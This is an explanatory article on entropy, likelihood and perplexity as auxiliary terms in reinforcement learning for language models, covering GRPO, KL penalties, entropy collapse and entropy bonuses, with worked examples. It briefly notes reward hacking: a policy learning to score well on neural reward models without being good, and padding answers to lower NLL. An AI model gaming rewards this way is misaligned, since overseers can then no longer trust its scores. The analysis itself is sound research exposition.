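# Entropy and Perplexity as Extra Training Signals for Language Models

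## Entropy, likelihood and perplexity, and how they enter training

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of human writing. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, some procedure scores them, and an optimiser shifts probability towards the answers with better scores. The objective often combines the score with auxiliary terms, each with its own weight. Developers often build these terms from token probabilities, which the training software computes anyway.

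Most of these extra training signals use one of two measurements. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how improbable a particular text is under a model, and perplexity is the same measurement on an exponential scale. Researchers disagree about how to use them. Some reward high entropy so that the model keeps trying different approaches, while others reward low entropy so that it becomes more confident. Others use likelihood to keep the model's writing close to ordinary language.

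### Measuring a next-token distribution

At each position the model has a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, $y_{<t}$. It computes a raw number (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) writes out the token-level entropy in this setting, with $s$ for the context and $a$ for a candidate token:

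$$H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The NLL of the first token is −ln 0.7, or 0.36 nats, and the NLL of each of the others is 2.30 nats. Entropy is the average of these values weighted by the tokens' probabilities, which here is 0.94 nats. The perplexity is the exponential of the entropy, or 2.56, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among two and a half tokens. An even split over all four tokens would give an entropy of 1.39 nats and a perplexity of 4, and complete certainty would give an entropy of 0 nats and a perplexity of 1.

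An entropy bonus raises the logits of tokens that are more surprising than average and lowers the logits of tokens that are less surprising than average, because the derivative of entropy with respect to the logit of token $a$ is $\pi(a)\,(\mathrm{NLL}(a) - H)$. In the example, the derivative is −0.41 for the most likely token and +0.14 for each of the three others. Entropy minimisation reverses the signs, and neither method takes into account whether a token is a good choice.

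For a whole text of $T$ tokens, NLL usually means the average per token, and perplexity is its exponential:

$$\mathrm{NLL}(y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \mathrm{PPL}(y) = e^{\mathrm{NLL}(y)}$$

Per-token NLL and perplexity put texts in the same order, so either works for ranking. They differ considerably as penalties. A text at 5 nats per token has five times the per-token NLL of a text at 1 nat but about 55 times the perplexity, so a penalty on raw perplexity falls mostly on the few samples with the highest perplexity.

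Cross-entropy brings in a second distribution. If tokens come from $P$ and a model $Q$ scores them, the average NLL is

$$H(P, Q) = -\sum_a P(a) \log Q(a) = H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$$

The last part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the extra surprise that comes from scoring with the wrong distribution. It is zero only when $P$ and $Q$ are the same. Let $P$ be the distribution above and let $Q$ be (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1), which has the same shape but a different most likely token. Each has an entropy of 0.94 nats. The cross-entropy is 2.11 nats and the KL divergence is 1.17 nats. The perplexity of $P$'s tokens under $Q$ is 8.2, more than the vocabulary size of four, because $Q$ puts most of its probability on the wrong token. So a model can have low entropy while its output has high perplexity under another model.

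KL divergence also depends on the order of its arguments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on post-training, works through both orders. If $P$ is a fixed body of text, its entropy is constant, so lowering a model's NLL on that text is the same as lowering KL(text ‖ model). This "forward" divergence is large when the model gives little probability to anything the text contains, so minimising it pushes the model to cover everything in the text. The "reverse" divergence, KL(model ‖ target), averages over the model's own samples. It is large when the model writes things to which the target gives little probability, and is hardly affected when the model leaves things out.

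### Reinforcement learning in outline

Researchers call the model in training the policy, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. One step of training starts from a batch of prompts. The policy samples answers token by token, and a reward function gives each answer a number $R$. The software subtracts a baseline, roughly the reward one would expect on that prompt, and the difference is the advantage $A$. The optimiser then follows the policy gradient:

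$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[A(y) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

This update raises the probability of every token in an answer that did better than expected and lowers it in an answer that did worse. It doesn't need the derivative of the reward, so any program can compute the reward. The baseline reduces noise without changing the average gradient, because $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)$ averages to zero over the policy's own samples. Probabilities must add up to one, so pushing all samples up equally cancels out.

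Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the usual algorithm, trains a second network of similar size to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper scheme, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question and scores each against the rest:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

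Every token of answer $i$ gets the same advantage. If 4 of 16 answers are right and right answers earn 1, the right ones get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, there is nothing to compare, and the question contributes no gradient from the reward. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant that filters such groups out. The full GRPO objective multiplies each advantage by the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ between the token's probability now and its probability when the sample was drawn, and clips the ratio so that one batch cannot move the policy too far:

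$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta\, \widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_{i,t}\Big)\right]$$

In much recent work the reward is verifiable, meaning that an automatic check produces it. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a setup that keeps the older objective but replaces the learned reward model with a verification function. In the best-known case, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek compared final answers with known ones for mathematics and ran test cases for code. It avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because, in large-scale training, the policy learned to produce answers that scored well on them without being good.

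The last term in the objective, weighted by $\beta$, is the KL penalty, an estimate of KL($\pi_\theta$ ‖ $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$). The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually of the policy before reinforcement learning. If the optimiser could solve the penalised problem exactly, the result would be the reference distribution with each answer reweighted by $\exp(R/\beta)$. A small $\beta$ lets the reward dominate, and a large one keeps the result close to the reference. The choice of $\beta$ varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, or about 25 times over a run of 10,400 steps. *Reasoning Curriculum* omitted the penalty to encourage exploration.

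### Adding a term to the reward or to the loss

A developer with an auxiliary quantity $f(y)$ can subtract it from the reward of each sampled answer or add it to the loss that the software differentiates. These sound like two ways of doing one thing. They generally are not. The average of $f$ over the policy's samples depends on the weights through two channels, since the weights decide which answers come up and may also enter the value of $f$ itself:

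$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[f(y)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[f(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{which answers come up}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta f(y)\big]}_{\text{the value of } f}$$

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, set this out for the KL penalty. A term in the reward acts only through the first channel, because the software treats the reward as a plain number. A term in the loss acts only through the second, because automatic differentiation cannot pass back through the sampling. Applied to the quantities in this field, the formula has some blunt consequences:

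- The NLL of a sampled answer under a fixed model does not contain the policy's weights, so its second channel is exactly zero. In the loss it does nothing at all. It has to go into the reward.
- The policy's own log-probability of its sample does contain the weights, but the second channel averages to zero, for the same reason that the baseline drops out. In the loss it adds only noise. In the reward it gives the gradient of the entropy of the policy's outputs.
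- Token-level entropy, summed over the whole vocabulary, works through both channels. In the loss it widens or narrows the distributions at the positions that the sampled answers passed through. In the reward it shifts probability towards answers that pass through wide or narrow positions.
- The NLL of human text involves no sampling from the policy. Ordinary differentiation is correct, and the term belongs in the loss.

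Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found open-source projects and published pseudocode that mistakenly differentiate a sampled KL estimate to get the gradient of the divergence. When they did this in a small tabular problem with the simplest estimate, the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, the divergence grew, probably because the updates were pure noise and the parameters drifted. They also point out that a loss built token by token gives at best a partial gradient for the whole sequence, since it leaves out the effect of early tokens on later ones.

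Shah and colleagues tested the placements on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they trained on MATH competition problems. Training was stable with the log-ratio in the reward. With the log-ratio in the loss, it became unstable at several penalty weights, though in theory this placement should have behaved like no penalty. The standard GRPO recipe puts a different estimate in the loss, $r - 1 - \log r$ with $r = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta$. This estimate of the divergence is unbiased, but its token-level gradient is that of the divergence with the two models swapped. Training with it was stable, but the results were worse than with the log-ratio in the reward. At $\beta = 0.05$, the log-ratio in the reward beat it on Qwen by an average relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training domain. On Llama the gains were 16% and 4%.

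Those margins come from two small models and one training set, and the reversal between Qwen and Llama suggests they are unreliable. The zero gradients follow from algebra and hold at any scale. When a paper reports that an auxiliary term made no difference, it is worth first checking whether the term was placed where it could affect training.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Papers use "entropy", "likelihood" and "perplexity" for several different measurements. The questions to ask are who wrote the text and which model scores it.

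| Quantity | Text from | Scored by | Minimising it favours | Maximising it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own token-level entropy | The policy (it sets the positions) | The policy, over the whole vocabulary | One near-certain token at each position | An even spread over the vocabulary, in the limit random tokens |
| NLL of the policy's samples under itself | The policy | The policy | Sharpening: more probability on outputs it already favours | Many different outputs, including ones it now rarely writes |
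| NLL of the policy's samples under a fixed model | The policy | A frozen model | Text the frozen model rates as most probable, with no value on variety | Text the frozen model rates as improbable, whether original or garbled |
| NLL of human text under the policy | People | The policy | Keeping probability on everything in the human text | Driving probability away from human text, without limit |

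Averaged over samples, the total NLL of the policy's answers under itself equals the entropy of its distribution over whole answers, which also equals the expected sum of token-level entropies along the way. On a single sample, NLL and entropy can differ. In the four-token example, the entropy is 0.94 whichever token is sampled, while the NLL is 0.36 with probability 0.7 and 2.30 otherwise. The two are also easy to confuse by name. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) catalogue rewards for confidence and list the average log-probability of a sampled answer as "trajectory-level entropy", next to actual token-level entropy.

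Length complicates the relation further. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), which builds an exploration objective from sequence log-probabilities, uses raw sums and warns that dividing by response length would define a different quantity. Summed NLL grows with every token, so rewarding it tends to favour long answers and penalising it tends to favour short ones. Averaging removes that bias, but a policy can then lower its average NLL by padding an answer with highly predictable tokens.

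The third quantity causes the most trouble because minimising NLL under a fixed model leads a policy to that model's single most probable output, although it looks as if it should make the policy imitate the model. With the fixed distribution from earlier (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1), a policy that copies it exactly has an average NLL of 0.94, while a policy that always writes the second token does better, at 0.36. Copying becomes the optimum only with some further pressure towards variety, such as the entropy part inside a KL penalty.

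### Measuring the side effects

A model is well calibrated if it is right about as often as its confidence implies: of the answers to which it gives 80%, about 80% should be correct. The confidence may be a probability the model states in words, or one that researchers compute from its token probabilities or from agreement among its samples. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $n$ answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its count $n_m$:

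$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\big|$$

If a model assigns 90% confidence to every answer and gets 70% right, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.20. Low entropy counts as an error by this measure only when the answers are wrong.

For diversity the common measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. With $n$ samples of which $c$ are correct, the standard estimate for one problem is

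$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

and researchers average it over problems. At $k = 1$ it is ordinary accuracy, the figure that rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 American mathematics competition while DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version with no supervised fine-tuning first. At larger $k$ it can move the other way. Suppose a policy solves one problem 60% of the time and another 10% of the time, and training then sharpens it until it always gives its most common answer, which is right on the first problem and wrong on the second. Pass@1 rises from 35% to 50%. Pass@16 falls from 91% to 50%.

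Language drift has no single agreed measure. The term covers both output whose form departs from ordinary usage, such as garbled or repetitive text, and output that looks normal but uses words that no longer have their usual meaning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning, which is a mild example of the first kind.

### Where researchers disagree

The oldest approach is to raise entropy. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) traces the entropy bonus to work by Williams and Peng in 1991 and treats entropy collapse, the rapid fall of the policy's entropy towards zero, as a sign that learning has stalled. It also reports that the plain bonus has brought little gain in language models, and proposes a modified one. Other methods do the opposite and reward confidence, with no answer key. They assume that a model's most probable answer is usually right.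 He et al. tested a range of these methods and concluded that they make the model's already likely answers more likely, which helps where its confidence tracks correctness and fails badly where it does not.

A separate group of methods focuses more on where the policy puts its probability than on how spread out that probability is. Some score the policy's text with another language model and reward text that model rates as likely. Others keep training on human text alongside the reward. Lambert describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, adding the log-likelihood of pretraining documents to the objective to recover performance lost on standard language benchmarks. Training on human text anchors the policy to what people wrote. A scoring model provides only an estimate of what people would write, but it can evaluate the policy's own answers.

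The remaining camp objects to constant pressure. Every entry in the table has a bad extreme, and a term with a fixed weight keeps pushing towards it even after the problem it was meant to solve is gone. A threshold term is zero until entropy or NLL crosses a set value, so it doesn't change the reward the rest of the time, but the right threshold is hard to choose.

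## The case for keeping entropy up

In reinforcement learning, the policy learns only from answers it generates itself, so an approach it no longer tries cannot earn a reward. If the policy uses a successful approach 5% of the time, there is a 56% chance that at least one of 16 sampled answers will use it. If early luck with another approach cuts that share to 0.1%, the chance drops to 1.6%, and training will rarely reinforce the original approach. Under GRPO, a question also stops contributing to the gradient once all 16 answers agree and so earn the same reward. Researchers who want high entropy therefore argue that a policy that becomes certain early stops trying alternatives and soon stops learning.

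Han Shen proves a version of this in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*. For a policy with a free logit for every token in every context, the gradient of the expected reward is at most twice the policy's entropy, so learning has to stop as entropy goes to zero. That is harmless if the policy has concentrated its probability on the right answers. For the other case, Shen proves that the shortfall in reward on any one question is at most the gradient divided by a factor proportional to the probability of the policy's most likely optimal answer. If the policy almost never writes an optimal answer, this bound allows a large shortfall even when the gradient is tiny.

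### The entropy bonus and its optimum

The standard remedy is Williams and Peng's 1991 entropy bonus, which adds a multiple of the policy's entropy to its reward. A3C, a 2016 algorithm known for learning video games, used the same bonus, as did PPO in 2017. Shen describes the benefits in games and robotics as strong. Most algorithms that developers now use on language models, including GRPO, leave the bonus out.

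A single next-token choice is enough to work out what the bonus asks for. Let token $a$ earn reward $r(a)$ and let $\alpha$ be the weight on entropy. The policy maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) - \alpha \sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a)$$

subject to the probabilities adding up to one. At the maximum, $r(a) - \alpha(\log \pi(a) + 1)$ must have the same value for every token, since otherwise the policy could gain by moving a little probability from one token to another. Solving for $\pi$ gives

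$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\exp(r(a)/\alpha)}{\sum_b \exp(r(b)/\alpha)}$$

A token with reward 1 is therefore $\exp(1/\alpha)$ times as probable as a token with reward 0. This ratio is the same for any vocabulary size, but a larger vocabulary has more tokens competing for probability. If one token has reward 1, all the others have reward 0, and $\alpha = 0.1$, the rewarded token is about 22,026 times as probable as each of the others. It gets 99.96% of the probability in a vocabulary of 10 tokens, but only 18% in a vocabulary of 100,000, where the other 82% goes to tokens with no reward. The entropy bonus can outweigh the reward in the larger vocabulary because an even spread over 100,000 tokens has an entropy of 11.5 nats, which adds 1.15 to the objective at this weight, while always choosing the rewarded token adds only 1. An even spread over 10 tokens would add 0.23.

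A smaller weight fixes the problem in this example. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the ratio is about 485 million, and the good token gets 99.98% of the probability even among 100,000 tokens. A large vocabulary therefore narrows the range of usable weights but does not rule out an entropy bonus. For the good token to get more than half the probability, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.46 with 10 tokens and below 0.087 with 100,000.

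Long answers narrow the range much further. If a single 1,000-token answer earns the reward and entropy counts at every token, the good answer has 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ alternatives, and the limit on $\alpha$ drops to about 0.00009. The limit is less strict in actual training, because a pretrained model starts with nearly all its probability on sensible tokens and the run ends long before the policy reaches the optimum. But the plain bonus still rewards uncertainty at every token, as much in the middle of a routine multiplication as at the choice between two proof strategies.

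### Why entropy falls in the first place

If an update changes the logit of token $a$ by $\Delta z(a)$, the derivative of entropy given earlier implies that, to first order,

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(a),\ \Delta z(a)\big)$$

Entropy falls when an update raises the logits of tokens that were already likely. Under an ordinary policy gradient, if each logit can change independently, the expected change is $\Delta z(a) = \eta\,\pi(a)A(a)$, where $\eta$ is the step size, $\pi(a)$ is the token's probability, and $A(a)$ is its advantage. So entropy falls when the likely tokens do better than average.

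In the earlier example, the policy gives four tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. If the first token is right, its advantage is +0.3 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.7, so the expected update lowers entropy by 0.114 nats per unit of step size. If one of the unlikely tokens is right instead, the expected update raises entropy by only 0.038 nats, a third as much. The first case is also more common, because pretrained models are right more often when they are confident, at least on problems they can solve.

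This is the covariance account that Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They trained eleven open models from four families with three algorithms and no KL penalty. The covariance stayed positive through most of training and closely matched the measured changes in entropy. Within the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the run, entropy had fallen by 73%, and the models had already made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. A simple curve fitted the relation between entropy $H$ and performance $R$:

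$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. When entropy reaches zero, performance reaches its maximum, $b - a$. Cui and colleagues conclude that the policy improves by using up entropy and stops improving when none is left.

The curve supports an entropy bonus less than it seems to. It describes runs without any intervention on entropy, and performance on the curve is highest where entropy is lowest. A bonus that only kept entropy higher along the same curve would therefore lower performance. The argument works only if an intervention changes $a$ and $b$ so that the policy reaches a given level of performance with more entropy left. The fit is also consistent with another explanation, that the policy learns most of what it can from the training questions early on and its entropy falls as a by-product.

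Cui and colleagues tested limiting the updates on the few tokens with the highest covariance, either by dropping those tokens' gradients (Clip-Cov) or by putting a KL penalty on them (KL-Cov). *Recipe*, the method's page in the documentation of the open-source training library verl, lists average improvements over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The larger model improved by about 15% on the 2024 and 2025 problem sets from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). These results are better than we would expect if falling entropy were only a by-product of training, though limiting the largest updates could also help for reasons unrelated to exploration.

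### What the plain bonus does in language models

Shen found that adding the plain entropy bonus to GRPO raised average scores only slightly. He trained two models of 1.5 billion parameters, one on 7,500 competition problems and the other on 40,000 problems, and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. The bonus raised the average score from 45.0% to 45.2% for the first model and from 61.6% to 62.5% for the second, but it lowered both models' scores on AIME 2024. It also sped up learning. With the bonus, the first model matched GRPO's best score in 49 GPU-hours instead of 57, and the second did so in 215 instead of 237. Cui and colleagues had earlier seen no change in validation accuracy when they varied the weight of the bonus.

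Shen's explanation is the vocabulary problem. With an entropy bonus of weight $\lambda$, his bound on the missing reward gains an extra part:

$$\lambda\big(T \log|\mathcal{A}| - \log|\mathcal{A}^*|\big)$$

$T$ is the maximum answer length, $|\mathcal{A}|$ the vocabulary size and $|\mathcal{A}^*|$ the number of optimal answers. This part grows with answer length and vocabulary size, and shrinks when many answers are optimal. It is a very loose bound. With Shen's settings for the first model ($\lambda = 0.002$ and answers of up to 3,072 tokens), a vocabulary of 100,000 and only one optimal answer, it comes to about 71, while a right answer earns perhaps 1. The bound therefore allows any outcome and cannot show that the bonus caused harm.

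His synthetic test is more informative. In a small problem with 100,000 possible actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal but not when fewer were.

AEnt addresses this by leaving the least likely tokens out of the entropy bonus. At each position it drops a third of the tokens for the first model and a quarter for the second, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and computes their entropy. The policy then gets no bonus for spreading probability over the dropped tokens. AEnt also adjusts the bonus's weight during training to keep this clamped entropy within a band, which is 0.15 to 0.24 nats for the first model. Average scores rose to 46.8% for the first model and 64.4% for the second. With AEnt, the first model took 35 GPU-hours to match GRPO's best score and kept improving after about step 175, by which point GRPO's entropy had largely run out and its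 score had levelled off.

It is less clear why AEnt works. If the dropped third is a share of the vocabulary, as Shen's definition reads, then 67,000 of 100,000 tokens remain and the highest possible entropy falls only from 11.5 to 11.1 nats. In the worked example at $\alpha = 0.1$, the good token would go from 18% to 25%, which is a small change for a method motivated by the size of the vocabulary. The adjustable weight does not obviously explain the gain either, since a constant weight gave similar test scores in Shen's comparison and mainly made the answers longer. The margins are also small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and Shen sampled each four times, so the first model's 2.5-point gain over GRPO is three more correct answers out of 120. Shen also picked each method's best checkpoint by its test scores.

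### Using entropy to find the important tokens

A bonus treats all uncertainty alike, but some of it is more useful than the rest. Cheng, Huang and colleagues, in *Reasoning with Exploration*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, measured where a Qwen2.5 model was uncertain while it solved mathematics problems. Entropy was higher at words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however", and in sentences where the model checked its own work. It was also higher in steps that the model had rarely taken before reinforcement learning. They concluded that training should put more weight on what the policy does at these points, and changed the advantage in three steps:

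1. Compute the advantage $A$ of each token as usual.
2. Compute the entropy $H_t$ of the next-token distribution at that position, and treat it as a plain number, so that the optimiser can't earn anything by raising it.
3. Add $\min(\alpha H_t,\ |A|/\kappa)$ to the advantage, with $\alpha = 0.4$ for GRPO and $\kappa = 2$. The cap keeps the addition to at most half the size of the original advantage, so a penalty never turns into a reward.

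In the earlier case of 4 right answers out of 16, a token in a right answer has an advantage of +1.73. The method adds 0.38 at a position with 0.94 nats of entropy, for a total of 2.11, but only 0.02 at a position with 0.05 nats. A token in a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, and at the 0.94-nat position the cap limits the addition to 0.29, which halves the penalty. The method therefore reinforces choices at uncertain positions more strongly when the answer was right and penalizes them less when it was wrong, but it doesn't reward the policy for uncertainty itself.

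Cheng and colleagues do not discuss one difficulty with adding entropy to the advantage. Entropy at a position depends on the context, not on which token the policy samples there, so adding it only changes the baseline, which has no effect on the average gradient. Without the cap, the entropy term should therefore do almost nothing on average, apart from effects of noise and of reusing a batch for several updates. The cap depends on how the answer turned out, so it can change the average gradient.

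Cheng and colleagues' own ablation fits this surprisingly well. Over eight scores, plain GRPO averages 48.4, the method without the cap 48.5, and the full method 52.0. They describe the cap as a safeguard against an oversized entropy term, but it may account for most of the improvement, and a few more runs would settle whether it does.

The method also leaves the policy slightly more certain than the baseline, with a final entropy of 0.17 nats. Cheng and colleagues compare this with 0.03 nats in a run without clip-higher. Clip-higher is a change to GRPO that raises the upper limit on the probability ratio, so that unlikely tokens can gain more probability from one batch. But both their method and their main baseline use clip-higher, so it is mostly clip-higher that prevents entropy from collapsing.

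On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the shaped advantage raised GRPO's single-attempt accuracy on all four benchmarks, by 0.7 to 3.2 points. With 256 attempts per problem, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 46.7% to 56.7%, still below the 66.7% the model scored before any reinforcement learning. Results on a small Llama model were mixed. Shaping beat the plain bonus on seven of the eight scores. The exception was single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, where shaping got 12.6% and the bonus got 16.0%. The weight $\alpha$ also has to be chosen carefully, since raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 with PPO cut the average score from 51.9 to 47.1.

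### Reweighting tokens by their effect on entropy

Three groups in 2026 went a step further and calculated what each sampled token does to entropy. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, derive the effect of one GRPO update on the entropy at the position where the policy sampled a token of probability $p$:

$$\frac{dH}{d\eta} = -A\,\Phi(p), \qquad \Phi(p) = p(\ln p + H) - \sum_v \pi_v^2(\ln \pi_v + H)$$

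$\Phi$ is positive for likely tokens and negative for unlikely ones. Rewarding a likely token therefore lowers entropy, and rewarding an unlikely token raises it. Penalizing either has the opposite effect. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, $\Phi$ is +0.16 for the first token and −0.38 for each of the others.

Luo and colleagues attribute collapse partly to frequency. The policy samples likely tokens more often, so most updates lower entropy. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) make the same argument in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. But frequency alone can't be the reason, because *STARE* also shows that $\Phi$ averages exactly zero over the policy's own samples. In the example, the policy samples the first token seven times in ten, but the larger effect of the unlikely tokens cancels this out. If rewards were unrelated to token probability, entropy would not drift,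 to first order. The drift comes from the correlation between advantage and probability, which is the covariance that Cui and colleagues identified.

Because most of the effects cancel, what remains is small, and a small correction can reverse it. Luo and colleagues' method goes as follows:

1. Gather all tokens from better-than-average answers in the batch and rank them by NLL, which they call surprisal.
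2. Take the top 10%, the tokens that the policy thought least likely.
3. Multiply the advantage of these tokens by 1.1 and leave the rest alone. A gate switches the extra weight off while the batch's average entropy is at or above a target, 0.3 nats in the main runs.

A second variant also multiplies the advantage of the most surprising tokens in worse-than-average answers by 0.9, which softens their penalty. With the gate removed, a multiplier of 1.01 slowed the decline in entropy, multipliers of 1.05 and above made entropy grow steadily, and 2.0 made training diverge. The method rewards uncertainty only at selected tokens, which were unlikely choices in successful answers. These tokens included "but" and "instead".

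Luo and colleagues compared reweighting with their own strengthened version of GRPO. Reweighting raised average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks from 49.1% to 54.4% for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 56.1% to 60.7% for a 32-billion-parameter model. Under the GRPO baseline, the 7-billion model's entropy fell to nearly zero by step 1,000, and its AIME accuracy peaked around then. With reweighting, its accuracy was still rising near the end of the 5,000-step run. The researchers also tried eight ways of favouring updates that raise entropy or weakening those that lower it. All eight beat the baseline on AIME, so the result is less likely to come from one lucky setting.

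Zhang and colleagues compute nearly the same quantity and call it entropy polarity. When they kept only the updates that raise entropy, the policy stayed varied but its reward suffered. When they kept only the updates that lower entropy, reward rose quickly at first, but then entropy shrank and training became unstable. Many of the updates that make a policy more certain are the ones that teach it the right answer, so suppressing them all would stop it from learning. Their method keeps both kinds and shifts weight between them according to how fast entropy is falling.

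Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, set the weights by a formula. For each batch they estimate the total entropy that the updates would add, $U$, and the total they would remove, $D$, and calculate

$$\lambda = \frac{D - U}{D + U}$$

Xu and colleagues multiply the entropy-raising updates by $1 + \lambda$ and the others by $1 - \lambda$. If $D$ is 3 and $U$ is 1, then $\lambda$ is 0.5, and both totals become 1.5. The estimated net change is zero, so the method aims to keep entropy roughly constant. Xu and colleagues describe the imbalance under GRPO as severe, and entropy fell from about 0.25 nats to almost nothing in the first 50 steps. But over a whole run with their method, $\lambda$ averaged about 0.001. This very small imbalance agrees with Luo and colleagues' finding that small weights are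 enough.

Shen, Zhang and Xu, each with colleagues, ran the plain bonus as a comparison. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over six mathematics benchmarks. The first column of scores is for GRPO, except that Zhang and colleagues used DAPO, a GRPO variant that includes clip-higher.

| Study and model | No entropy term | Plain bonus | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 45.0 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
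| Shen, R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 61.6 | 62.5 | 64.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3 | 32.6 | 33.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5 14B | 37.3 | 37.5 | 39.0 |
| Xu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 45.5 | 47.8 | 52.4 |
| Xu and colleagues, Qwen3 4B | 44.8 | 48.0 | 51.9 |

The bonus beat no bonus in every row, though by less than a point in four of the six. The researchers in each study were proposing a rival method and had little reason to tune the bonus carefully, so these figures probably understate its benefit. However, the bonus is supposed to raise the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in several attempts, and in Xu and colleagues' runs on the 7-billion-parameter model it lowered that chance. With 32 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the figure fell from 59.8% under GRPO to 50.1% with the bonus. Entropy grew out of control after about 400 steps, and the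 answers became much longer.

Xu and colleagues also report a result that complicates the case for keeping entropy up. They trained a version of GRPO that makes one update per batch instead of eight smaller ones, with a higher learning rate and no measures to maintain entropy. Its entropy collapsed just as quickly, but it averaged 50.1% on both models, ahead of the plain bonus and clip-higher. On the 7-billion-parameter model, this change accounts for 4.6 of the 6.9 points by which their full method beat ordinary GRPO, and balancing entropy added the other 2.3.

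## The case for pushing entropy down

In Cui and colleagues' runs, performance rose as entropy fell. Some researchers go further and reward certainty directly. They assume that a model is more often right when it is confident. If so, developers can use confidence in place of labels and train on questions without known answers. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider this assumption reasonable for modern models, because pretraining has already made them capable at many tasks.

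The assumption has to hold among answers to the same question. Let $p$ be the policy's share of right answers to one question, and suppose a small update multiplies the probability of each answer $y$ by $\exp(\eta\,r(y))$ and rescales, where $r$ is the confidence reward. To first order, the share of right answers changes by

$$\Delta p \approx \eta\,p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{right}} - \bar r_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

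where the bars denote the average reward of the right and of the wrong answers. Accuracy rises if the right answers are the more confident ones on average, and falls if the wrong ones are. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, motivate their method partly by the observation that models are less confident on difficult problems. That is a comparison between questions, and GRPO removes it by subtracting each question's average reward. They also cite evidence of the right kind, that their confidence measure is good at picking the best of several answers to one question.

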